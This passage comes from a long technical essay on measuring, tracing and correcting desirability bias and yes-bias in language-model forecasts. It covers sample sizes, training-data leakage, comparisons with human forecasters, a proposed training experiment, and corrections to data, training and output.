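Most of the variation in *b* comes from chance in the outcomes. Its standard deviation is roughly the square root of the Brier score, or 45 points for a model that scores 0.20. For *a* and *c*, the outcomes cancel out. OptimismBench scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 12 points across scenarios. Since *a* is half of that score, its standard deviation would be 3 to 6 points, and the table uses 6 to be cautious. The table also assumes 6 points for *c*, which nobody has measured this way.

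| Tilt to detect | Events needed for *a* or *c* | Events needed for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11 | 635 |
| 3 points | 31 | 1,764 |
| 1 point | 282 | 15,876 |

OptimismBench's 60 scenarios are plenty for measuring yes-bias, but testing for a 5-point tilt toward good news requires over 600 resolved events. These figures assume that events are independent, so an analyst with many questions about one election or economy needs more.

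If the regression treats the four answers about an event as independent, its standard error for *b* will be half the true value, so the analyst has to cluster the errors by event.

Two methods need fewer events than comparing the model with outcomes, but they give only partial information about *b*. The first compares the model's forecasts with market prices. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 70 events are enough to detect a 5-point tilt, but this measures only the model's tilt relative to the market's. The second compares two models on the same events, which shows which one tilts more toward desirable outcomes but not whether either is accurate.

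### Leaked outcomes

All of these tests assume that the model doesn't remember the outcome from its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a forecast affected by such a leak as a blend:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the weight of the leaked information. The blend multiplies the signed error by 1 − *w* and the squared error by (1 − *w*)². If *w* is 0.5, a 10-point tilt shrinks to 5 points and the Brier score improves by 75%. A wishful model would therefore look more accurate and less wishful than it is.

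Spiro argues that leakage can hide a directional bias but not create one. That is true only if the model remembers events that happened and events that didn't equally well. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and without leakage a model would give each a 50% chance. News reports raise its forecast to 75% for the events that happened, but the others go unreported and stay at 50%. The average forecast is now 62.5%, so an unbiased model appears to have a yes-bias of 12.5 points. If newspapers cover welcome surprises more thoroughly than unwelcome ones, or the reverse, leakage will also distort *b*.

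An experiment by Zhang and Stadie shows another way leakage can create a lean. They trained two copies of a Qwen base model on news-style documents about forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the results. Of those results, 83% were "no", and that copy began to lean towards "no" on other questions too, including some whose results were not in its training data.

Leaked questions are hard to remove afterwards. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right answer with more than 95% confidence, and repeated the analysis without these questions, which were 27% of the total. But easy questions also meet this test. The human forecasters' Brier score worsened from 0.084 to 0.100 without the flagged questions, which suggests that many of them were easy. Since the models had almost no error on the flagged questions, dropping them raises the average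 signed error by more than a third, whether or not any had leaked.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff isn't a reliable test for leakage either. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which analysts usually take for leakage. This is probably because models legitimately know more about the lead-up to events that happen closer to their cutoffs. With better controls, Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5, but their tests could have missed smaller leaks in the other models.

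Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events also fails. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic statistics from a past date, such as May 2005, and asked them to forecast the US interest rate a year later, with strict instructions to use no other knowledge from after 2002. They then changed only the dates, so the statistics appeared to come from 2030. A model that followed the instructions should have given the same forecasts both times, but none did.

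Models that search the web can find the answer even if they never saw it in training. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched Google for pages from before each of 393 questions opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026). For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. One of these pages was a 2016 article about North Korea with a link beside it to news of a missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with pages that gave away the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks and 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks.

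The safest resolved questions for testing a model are those that opened after its release. Its stated training cutoff is a less reliable guide to which answers it may have seen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting in mid-November when a prompt told it its cutoff was later, although it may have guessed the date from earlier news. If the model can use a search tool, its searches still need to be limited to an archive of pages saved before each question's forecast date.

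The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In the earlier example of building projects due in December, a question can resolve by June only if the project has finished, so a model that knows the test date can deduce a "yes". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends keeping only questions for which every possible answer can be confirmed by the test date.

Questions that nobody can answer yet avoid leakage completely. The analyst can estimate *a* and *c* from them on the day the model is released, save the forecasts, and calculate *b* once the outcomes are known.

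## How to trace a model's tilt to its source

Suppose a model's forecasts are on average 5 percentage points too high for welcome events and 5 points too low for unwelcome ones. The model may have learned this tilt from what people wrote, or post-training may have created it. It's also possible that the model has no tilt and that something forecasters had no good reason to expect changed the outcomes. For example, if a pandemic starts after the forecasts are made, fewer festivals and factory openings will go ahead than any sensible person expected, and every forecaster will look too hopeful that year.

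These explanations predict different results:

| Test | The model copied people | Post-training caused it | The questions were hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the forecasts in other years and countries | Tilt remains | Tilt remains | Tilt averages out |
| Keep the base model, change the post-training | Tilt stays similar | Tilt changes | No effect |
| Keep the post-training, change the pretraining text | Tilt changes | Tilt stays similar | No effect |
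| Give the model the news it lacked | Tilt may remain | Tilt may remain | Errors shrink |

Outsiders can't run the two middle tests on most commercial models because, as *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* points out, researchers usually have only the finished model, not its pretraining text or alignment data. Much of the case for copying therefore comes from comparing finished models' errors with people's.

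### Do models make the same errors as people?

Many people think models inherit human biases, and *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that they reproduce all of them, often in exaggerated form. The most direct evidence for forecasts comes from Spiro, who found that three models gave probabilities 7 to 14 points too high on 568 Metaculus questions.

Spiro reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another, although competing companies built them. The models' average errors by topic also had a correlation of 0.87 with those of Metaculus's human forecasters on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those forecasters couldn't have got their errors from ChatGPT, so Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

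The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so all three errors on a question contain the same outcome. If one forecaster always answered 50% and another always answered 60%, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1.

Even good forecasters with unrelated mistakes would have correlated errors, because the same luck in the outcomes affects them all. Suppose the true chance on each question is either 20% or 80%, and two models each miss it by about 20 points in random directions. Luck in the outcomes contributes 0.16 to the variance of both models' errors, and each model's own mistakes add 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 0.80, which is slightly higher than Spiro's figure.

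Luck probably doesn't explain all of the 0.77, however. The published figures imply that the models' errors had a shared variance of about 0.125. The human crowd's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084, so luck that nobody could foresee accounts for at most about two-thirds of the shared variance. The rest could come from missing information, because the models received only a question's title and background while the crowd could follow the news.

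*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a better measure for multiple-choice questions. It counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It still finds substantial agreement, especially between more accurate models. This measure is useless for yes-or-no forecasts, which have only one wrong answer, but it would work for questions such as which of five companies will launch a product first. An analyst could then check whether the wrong answer that models share tends to be the outcome people wanted.

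Another method separates a forecaster's bias from its lack of information and its random noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies it to models trained with different scoring rules. Training with the Brier score produced the largest estimated gain from information, while another rule produced the largest gain from reduced bias. If an analyst ran this calculation separately on welcome and unwelcome events, wishful thinking should appear as biases in opposite directions, and the difficulty of the questions should appear mainly as missing information.

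Spiro's second correlation rests on the five topics below. The errors are in percentage points, and the question counts cover the period before ChatGPT.

| Topic | Questions | Models' average error | People's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16 | +24.9 | +25.0 |
| Society | 31 | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| Health | 34 | +12.1 | −1.6 |
| Economics | 20 | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +7.4 | +6.8 |

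With so few topics, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation this strong about 5% of the time (p = 0.053). Without the technology row, the correlation falls to 0.55, which could easily be chance with four topics. The technology figures depend on only 16 questions, and the models' and people's averages both use the same outcomes. If three of the events that didn't happen had happened, both averages would have fallen by more than 10 points.

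On questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that human forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' errors, but also says the change may be noise, since each topic had only 6 to 19 questions. A test that reshuffled the data showed that chance could easily produce such a change (p = 0.92).

Even a reliable match wouldn't show that the models had inherited wishful thinking. The models overestimated "yes" on all five topics, and Spiro didn't record which outcomes people wanted.

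The copying explanation fits poorly with the results on health and economics. People's forecasts on these topics were about right on average, but the models' forecasts were 8 to 12 points too high. The models may have learned from less careful writers than Metaculus forecasters, or the extra error may have another source.

If people start copying models, tracing a bias will become harder, because human forecasts will contain the models' errors. Spiro looked for such copying in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts did move towards the models', but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After accounting for that, a 10-point gap between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points (95% interval −0.3 to +0.7). Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy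 them, so the result may differ on other sites. Forecasts made before November 2022 are the safest choice for a sample of human forecasts without chatbots' influence.

### What stock forecasts reveal

Finance has decades of data on human expectations, so it is easier to compare models with people there. Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, gave GPT-3.5 headlines from 300 randomly chosen *Wall Street Journal* articles for each month from 1984 to 2021. For each headline, the model predicted whether the news would raise or lower the S&P 500 share index and 13 other economic quantities.

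The model's monthly expectations for shares had an average correlation of 0.47 with surveys of individual investors and chief financial officers. Like the surveys, they were flawed in that they rose after the market had risen and tended to be higher before lower returns. The correlation persisted in articles published after the model's training data ended, so memory of the surveys is unlikely to explain it.

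Bybee notes that this extrapolation could come from either the model or the articles. If journalists write more cheerfully after a good year for shares, a neutral reader of their articles would also sound more cheerful. Bias in the prompt text is a possible source that is easy to overlook, because it can look like bias in the model.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) repeats this setting with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, and examines its internal activity. The model reads the same news, and only the name of the quantity to forecast changes. Researchers could adapt this to look for wishful thinking by keeping the news fixed and changing which outcome the reader wants.

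A simpler way to rule out the articles as the source is to remove them. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o only numbers, without company names. They used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a site where people had ranked ten shares by expected performance over the following week. For each contest, the model saw the same shares' returns over the previous 12 weeks and ranked the shares itself.

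GPT-4o extrapolated strongly, putting far more weight on the latest week than on any other. By one measure, its extrapolation was about three times as strong as people's (38.0 against 12.2), although people also had other information. Extrapolating was a mistake, because shares that had done well recently tended to do slightly worse the next week. The result was similar for weeks after the model's training data ended. Biased articles in the prompt therefore can't fully explain extrapolation, at least in GPT-4o.

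To test for optimism, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for individual shares and asked for the next month's return. Its forecasts averaged 2.0% across 485 usable answers, compared with 1.38% in the data it was given and 1.12% in the month that followed. Over a year, 2.0% a month compounds to about 27% and 1.12% to about 14%.

The gap between forecasts and actual returns in this sample could be due to chance (p = 0.11). But an earlier version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* reports a run with 10,000 cases in which the gap was similar (2.2% forecast, 1.15% actual) and statistically significant. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o forecast 4.11%, which would multiply an investment more than a hundredfold over that period.

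They also asked GPT-4o for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Its ranges did so 69% of the time, whereas ranges taken directly from past returns would have done so 78% of the time. In a survey the paper cites, the market's return fell inside chief financial officers' 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

The table compares these errors and asks whether people need a wish to make them.

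| Error | In people | In GPT-4o | Does it need a wish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Owning a share makes people more hopeful about it | Forecast 2.0%, past average 1.38% | Often, but not always |
| Ranges too narrow | 80% ranges held 36% of results | 80% ranges held 69% | No, though people may enjoy feeling sure |
| Extrapolation | Recent winners ranked too high | About three times as strong | No |

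People extrapolate whether or not they have a stake in the outcome. GPT-4o's extrapolation doesn't seem to depend on returns being desirable either, since it hardly changed when Chen and colleagues relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows. Overconfidence can be a motivated belief about one's own ability, but it doesn't make a forecaster favour one outcome over another.

Of the three, only optimism could be desirability bias, and even optimism can have other causes. Investors buy the shares whose prospects they have overestimated, so owners can be too optimistic without wishful thinking. GPT-4o forecast a negative return in only 0.62% of its answers, perhaps because finance textbooks teach that investors should expect a positive one. That can't fully explain its optimism, because its middle and high forecasts were also above the historical averages.

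Other details fit poorly with wishful thinking. GPT-4o underestimated the best case, which a hopeful investor should exaggerate. Returns exceeded the top of its range 19% of the time instead of the expected 10%.

GPT-4o also differed from people in ways we wouldn't expect if it were simply copying them. People react more to a share's losses than to its gains, while GPT-4o reacted more to recent gains. People are more optimistic when they see a chart of prices than a chart of returns, but GPT-4o was more optimistic when it saw returns. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green, adds that people become less optimistic when they have to give a probability for each range of returns, but models do not. However, few people write about how charts affect them, so a model might learn optimism from human commentary without learning these effects.

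The models also aren't consistently bullish. On average, GPT-3.5 judged *Wall Street Journal* news to be bad for shares almost twice as often as it judged it to be good (27% against 15%). Given only the market's past returns, GPT-4o made more bullish forecasts than bearish ones, by a margin of 37 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points among individual investors in a long-running survey. Newspapers print bad news more readily than good, which may explain some of the difference between the two models' results. A bullish forecast is also often right, because share prices rise more often than they fall.

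Market forecasts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) also found that independent models shared a bullish error in live trading. This agreement suggests a common source, but it can't show which training stage was responsible, because all these models learned from similar text and went through similar post-training. A desirability swap, which randomly assigns the user either a share or a bet against it, could test whether the optimism follows the user's wishes.

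### Do models respond to human motives?

If models have learned to reason as motivated people do, they should respond to the same cues. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* tested this by repeating four political experiments from 2013 to 2016, with 8,558 human participants in the original studies. The topics included an energy law, fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. In one experiment, some participants learned which party supported the energy law and that they would later have to justify their party loyalty. This made them agree more with their own party. Others had to justify their opinion of the law, which encouraged them to be accurate.

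The researchers gave ten models the same information and questions, then checked whether average support rose and fell across conditions as it had in people. It mostly didn't. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order, the scores ran from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three were significantly above zero. Asking models to explain their reasoning didn't improve the match.

Refusals limit these results. Only three models answered often enough for the researchers to analyse all four experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, often declined to answer in the energy experiment when the prompt gave no motive. If a model refuses in some conditions and answers in others, researchers can't tell how the cue would have changed its opinion.

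The larger problem is that these models had no party loyalty. Hearing that Democrats support a law gives a lifelong Democrat a reason to like it, but a model without an assigned identity has no such reason. The experiments also measured support for policies, and a person can support a law without expecting it to pass.

A model can also learn to repeat supporters' hopeful forecasts without reasoning as supporters do, even if reminding it of party loyalty never changes its answer. The replication is therefore good evidence against using these models as stand-ins for partisan voters, but weak evidence that they haven't picked up supporters' forecasts.

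Assigning the model a character gives it a loyalty it otherwise lacks. The replication cites earlier work in which models with assigned identities showed humanlike motivated reasoning. When its researchers gave models an age, education, party and seven other traits, the match with people remained poor, with every score below 0.24. But they tried this only on the experiment about fracking and carbon nanotubes, the only one with suitable published data on its participants. Models had already supported the technologies in almost every condition of that experiment, which left little room for a cue to change their answers.

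Having a model play a character sometimes brings the bias back in its forecasts, as it did when two of the four models described earlier answered as die-hard sports fans. Those models must have learned that fans are hopeful from human writing or from people's feedback, but playing a fan on request doesn't show that they forecast like one when they aren't asked to.

Characters can also add their own tilt. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), researchers had models write descriptions of American voters and then vote as those people. The more detail a model wrote, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until the Democrat won every state. This happened with different models. A researcher using characters should therefore write short descriptions by hand, create matching ones for both sides, and look at the gap between their forecasts. A general lean in the model's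 writing would affect both sides and largely cancel out.

### What post-training changes

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training leads models to make similar mistakes. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the one marked as better more likely. Ten copies of a model traded in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

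To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after DPO. The errors of different copies became much more alike:

| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

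A standard formula shows what this does to a crowd of *N* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* (rho):

number of independent forecasters they are worth = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten copies of the smaller model were equivalent to 1.7 independent forecasters before DPO and 1.2 afterwards. Adding more copies hardly helps, and simulated markets were about equally accurate with anywhere from 5 to 40 traders.

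This shows that preference training can make answers more uniform, but not that it makes them more hopeful. If copies of a model are each right 65% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0 when each copy's mistakes fall on random questions, and 1 when every copy fails on the same 35% of questions. Training that makes a model answer more consistently will therefore raise the correlation even if the model learns no new belief. The correlation also changed with how randomly a finished model picked its words. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed.

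Their before-and-after comparisons also involve copies of one model, so they don't explain why models from different companies agree. The correlation was 0.40 across four model families and 0.68 between copies of the same model. The questions were about facts, not future events, and nobody had a stake in the answers. To connect this result with wishful thinking, researchers would have to measure the average signed error on welcome and unwelcome events before and after DPO.

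In the comparisons of base models and assistants described earlier, post-training raised the yes-bias of Llama models and lowered that of Qwen models. Cho and Koshiyama also found that differences between models explained 35% of the variation in their scores, while differences between subjects such as health and business explained only 4%. If the models had copied a common human bias from similar text, they should differ less from one another. But these scores measure yes-bias, so they can't show where a tilt towards wanted outcomes comes from.

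It is also risky to conclude that post-training created a bias just because the base model didn't show it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a case where that conclusion would have been wrong. They began with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose assistant versions were biased in opposite directions on some tests, including one of the tendency to judge arguments by whether their conclusions are believable. On one measure of this tendency, which runs from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero, while the OLMo assistant scored −0.32 and the T5 assistant +0.50.

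Fine-tuning made this bias visible, but the base model largely determined its direction. When the researchers swapped the two sets of training examples, most OLMo copies kept a negative score and most T5 copies kept a positive one.

They then measured 32 biases, including framing and loss aversion, in copies trained with three random seeds (the settings that fix the order of examples and other random details). Copies with the same base model had more similar biases than copies with the same fine-tuning data. Grouping the copies by base model scored 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a grouping fits, while grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had trained showed the same pattern.

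Both scores are low, so neither grouping explains most of the differences. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as training text, so the "base model" effect isn't purely an effect of text. The study used instruction examples without preference training, so it doesn't show whether raters' taste for good news could override what a base model has learned. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites earlier findings that alignment weakened some biases and instruction tuning introduced others.

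Some developers publish the versions of a model saved during training, which lets researchers see when a bias appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined up to 122 saved versions of each of three OLMo 2 models, from early pretraining to the final reinforcement learning, and found that the models acquired biases mostly early in pretraining. Running a desirability swap on the same versions would show whether wishful forecasts also appear early. Timing alone wouldn't identify the text responsible, because pretraining includes nearly all of a model's training text.

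### An experiment with a known tilt

Nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models on forecasts with different amounts of wishful thinking. Researchers could do this with one open base model and about 10,000 forecasting questions on topics such as politics, sport and business.

They would begin with forecasts that are as unbiased as possible, and keep only those between 15% and 85%. Raters would mark which outcome most people would want, and each question would ask about either the wanted outcome or its opposite. The researchers would then make three versions of the data:

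training forecast = unbiased forecast + *t* × *D*

As before, *D* is +1 for wanted outcomes and −1 for unwanted ones. The tilt *t* is 0, 5 or 10 points. In the 10-point version, a 60% forecast becomes 70% if people want the event and 50% if they don't. With equal numbers of questions about wanted and unwanted outcomes, the average forecast is the same in every version, so the copies shouldn't differ in yes-bias.

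A fourth version of the data would raise or lower each forecast by 10 points at random, regardless of what people want. Its forecasts would be as inaccurate as those in the 10-point version, but without a tilt. If models trained on it also made more wishful forecasts, the cause would be something other than the wishes in the data.

The test would use new topics, such as health and science, and wouldn't mention anyone's wishes. All the copies would answer the same questions, so difficult questions and bad luck would affect them equally. The researchers could therefore compare the copies before any of the events resolved, and would need outcomes only to find out how biased the 0-point copies were.

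Each version needs several training runs, because randomness in training can change a model's biases. Suppose this randomness typically shifts a model's tilt by 1 point. With five runs per version, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 1.8 points or more. Adding test questions couldn't make up for too few runs.

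The invented results below show the tilt on new topics, in points, if the base model already had a tilt of 2 and unbiased training left it unchanged.

| Result | *t* = 0 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 10 | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 2 | 7 | 12 | The model learned a general habit of favouring wanted outcomes |
| Partial transfer | 2 | 4 | 6 | The habit spreads to new topics, but only 40% of it |
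| Threshold | 2 | 2 | 7 | Small tilts in human data may be harmless |
| No transfer | 2 | 2 | 2 | The model learned no general habit |

If the tilt does not transfer, the researchers should also test new questions on the original topics. A tilt there would mean the model had learned which kinds of event to overrate, such as wins by popular teams, without connecting them to what people want. If there is still no tilt, the training may have been too weak, or the model may have been unable to tell what people want.

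In a second stage, researchers would give every copy the same preference training and repeat the test. If the gap between the 0-point and 10-point copies shrinks, post-training reduces inherited bias, and if it grows, post-training amplifies it. If every copy becomes more hopeful by the same amount, post-training adds a tilt of its own. To test whether the raters are responsible, researchers could train some further copies on the choices of raters who reward accuracy and others on the choices of raters who reward encouragement.

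Fine-tuning on numerical forecasts only roughly imitates pretraining, in which hopeful opinions are scattered through ordinary text. Researchers could come closer by putting the same forecasts into invented news stories and forum posts and continuing the base model's pretraining on those. Training copies of the model from scratch on different collections of text would be more realistic but far more expensive. Zhang and Stadie's leakage experiment used the cheaper approach, which was enough to change how a model answered unrelated questions.

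Full or partial transfer would show that a model can learn a tilt towards wanted outcomes from human forecasts in its training data. It wouldn't prove that a particular commercial model got its tilt that way, but it would let researchers estimate how much of the tilt could have come from those forecasts. If 40% of a tilt transfers and the human forecasts in a model's training data lean 3 points towards wanted outcomes, the model should inherit about 1.2 points. If the model's tilt is 8 points, most of it would have come from somewhere else.

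## How to correct the data, the training and the output

A developer can correct a model's bias without knowing where it came from, by changing the training data, the training or the finished forecasts. But many remedies affect only one of the three biases that the measurement protocol separates: yes-bias (*a*), a bias towards outcomes most people would welcome (*b*), and a bias towards what the user wants (*c*). Removing the yes-bias, for example, can make a model look much better without changing its wishful thinking.

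### Correcting the data

The simplest change to a set of human forecasts is to give more weight to people who forecast often or have a good record. On Kalshi, weighting traders by money instead of equally almost eliminated the partisan gap in their bets. Weighting by record is riskier when the record is short. Suppose a supporter gives a candidate a 70% chance, an opponent says 50%, and the candidate wins. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25. If the developer weights people by the inverse of their score, the supporter gets 74% of the weight. If the two give the same forecasts for the next race, where the true chance is 60%, the weighted average is 64.7%, so one win has pushed it almost 5 points too high. A long record that includes wins for both sides reduces this problem, but the football fans described earlier stayed hopeful even as their picks improved.

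If the data show what each forecaster wanted, the developer can give both sides the same total weight. Suppose 81 supporters say 70% and 9 opponents say 50%. The plain average is 68%, but if each opponent counts nine times as much as a supporter, it falls to 60%. The cost is precision, because the result now depends heavily on nine people. A standard formula for the effective sample size is:

effective number of people = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

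Here it gives 162² ÷ 810, or about 32 people instead of 90.

Balancing removes all of the bias only if the two sides are equally biased in opposite directions. If supporters say 70% and opponents correctly say 60%, the balanced average is 65%, which is still too high. Professional growth forecasts may have this kind of one-sided bias, since only the Republican economists became more optimistic under their own party's presidents. In a company where everyone wants the product to ship on time, there is no other side to give more weight to.

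Once a question has resolved, the developer can replace its forecasts with the outcome. This removes the forecasters' bias but adds the noise of single outcomes, so it works best for kinds of question that come up often. It doesn't work for ordinary commentary, which has no single number to replace. One suggestion for commentary is to add the result to the end of each old post, so that the model reads the hopeful forecast together with what happened.

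A developer can also teach a model to ignore the user's wishes by making two copies of each training question. In one copy, the user will win an office prize if the event happens, and in the other, the user will win if it doesn't. Both copies have the same training target, so responding to the wish doesn't bring the model's answer closer to it. This should reduce *c*, though researchers don't appear to have tested it on forecasting models. It can't reduce *b*, because if the target is a wishful 70%, the model learns 70% from both copies. As in a desirability swap, the wishes must carry no information. Otherwise the model may learn to ignore well-informed people, such as a director who hopes to complete a merger.

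### Correcting the training

Training on outcomes needs a proper scoring rule and, as Bereket and Leskovec showed, a version of reinforcement learning that doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. Turtel and colleagues used the negative Brier score as the reward. When the model failed to give a usable number, one of their schemes gave a penalty of 1, the worst possible, and the other gave 0.25, the same as for answering 50%. Even the milder penalty gives a model no reason to avoid hard questions, because if it believes the chance is *p* and reports that honestly, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25.

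Training for too long on the same outcomes can push forecasts towards 0 or 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests stopping early to prevent this. Xu and colleagues warn that a model may also learn to repeat the base rate, or to produce reasoning that justifies whatever happened. They also recommend comparing any such training with a simple correction to the untrained model's output, since the correction might achieve the same improvement with much less computation.

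Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) make a comparison of this kind in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, using 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Qwen3-32B had a Brier score of 0.158, and the version that *Future-as-Label* trained on outcomes scored 0.137. But the original model also reached 0.137 after isotonic regression, a standard correction that moves each forecast towards how often events with similar forecasts happened. The trained model was only slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The test may understate the benefit of training, because *Future-as-Label* trained its model to forecast from supplied information and Dai and colleagues gave it only the question. Still, a developer with a few thousand resolved questions should try isotonic regression before training on outcomes.

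**Mixing prices and outcomes.** When similar resolved questions are scarce, the developer can mix market prices into the target:

target = *w* × price + (1 − *w*) × outcome

If prices carry a tilt *b*, the model learns a tilt of *w* × *b*. The squared error is smallest when:

*w* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *b*²), where *V* = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

*V* is the variance due to luck in the average of *n* similar outcomes. The table shows the best weight on the price and the tilt the model learns for events with a 60% chance of happening.

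| Similar resolved questions | Weight if prices tilt by 3 points | Tilt learned | Weight if prices tilt by 10 points | Tilt learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| 267 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 2,400 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

These weights minimise the total error, so they leave a lot of tilt when outcomes are scarce. A developer who wants to limit the tilt to *t* points should also keep *w* at or below *t* ÷ *b*. If prices tilt by 3 points and the limit is 1 point, the price should get at most a third of the weight. If outcomes depend on each other, the developer should use a smaller *n*.

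*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) blends the known outcome of a merger with the market-implied probability from a week after the forecast date, because training on outcomes alone encouraged overconfident forecasts, especially early on. The market probability's weight falls smoothly from 0.3 when the companies announce the deal to zero as the deal nears its resolution. If traders' optimism made that probability 10 points too high throughout, the training target would be 3 points too high at the announcement, and this error would shrink to zero by the end.

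Training on outcomes as well as human forecasts doesn't cancel a bias in the forecasts. Dai and colleagues used both to train a small model to adjust other models' forecasts. With Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts as input, the adjusted Brier score was 0.126. When the researchers added 10 points to every human forecast in the training data, the score worsened to 0.137. Leaving out the human forecasts gave 0.127, so using biased forecasts was worse than using none. The added points raised forecasts of welcome and unwelcome events alike, which imitates yes-bias rather than wishful thinking.

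**Penalising incoherent pairs.** A developer can also penalise a model when its probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 100%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a Qwen model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts this way. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, including its opposite. The Qwen model read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for the whole group, and training minimised:

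loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × squared distance from the original forecasts + 0.33 × incoherence

The incoherence of a complement pair is (P(event) + P(opposite) − 1)², so answers of 70% and 50% give 0.04. On 1,587 later questions, the typical gap between a pair's sum and 100% fell from about 22 points to 7, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

The penalty made the forecasts more coherent but not more accurate. Without it, violations of rules about sums fell by only 52% instead of 86%, but the Brier score still improved by 9.7%, which is not statistically different from the result with the penalty. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from reading GPT-5.1's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

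The penalty can't detect wishful thinking, because it is zero for a model that answers 80% and 20% when the true probabilities are 60% and 40%. The loss term that keeps forecasts close to the originals may even preserve their bias.

### Correcting the output

Users of commercial models usually can't change the data or the training, but they can change the forecasts they receive.

**Averaging with the opposite.** The user can ask about the event and its opposite in separate conversations, then calculate:

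corrected forecast = (P(event) + 1 − P(opposite)) ÷ 2

If the true chance of a welcome event is *p*, the two answers are on average *p* + *a* + *b* and 1 − *p* + *a* − *b*. The formula combines them into *p* + *b*, which removes the yes-bias *a* but leaves the desirability tilt *b*. The invented models below all forecast a welcome event with a true chance of 60%.

| Model | P(event) | P(opposite) | Corrected forecast | Remaining error |
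|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-biased | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Coherent optimist | 80% | 20% | 80% | +20 |
| Both biases | 75% | 35% | 70% | +10 |

Averaging forecasts over opposite wishes removes *c* in the same way, although leaving the user's wish out of the prompt is easier. In the invented results used to explain the measurement protocol, averaging all four versions of the question gives a forecast of 51%. Good outcomes happened 46% of the time, so the remaining error is the 5-point tilt towards good news.

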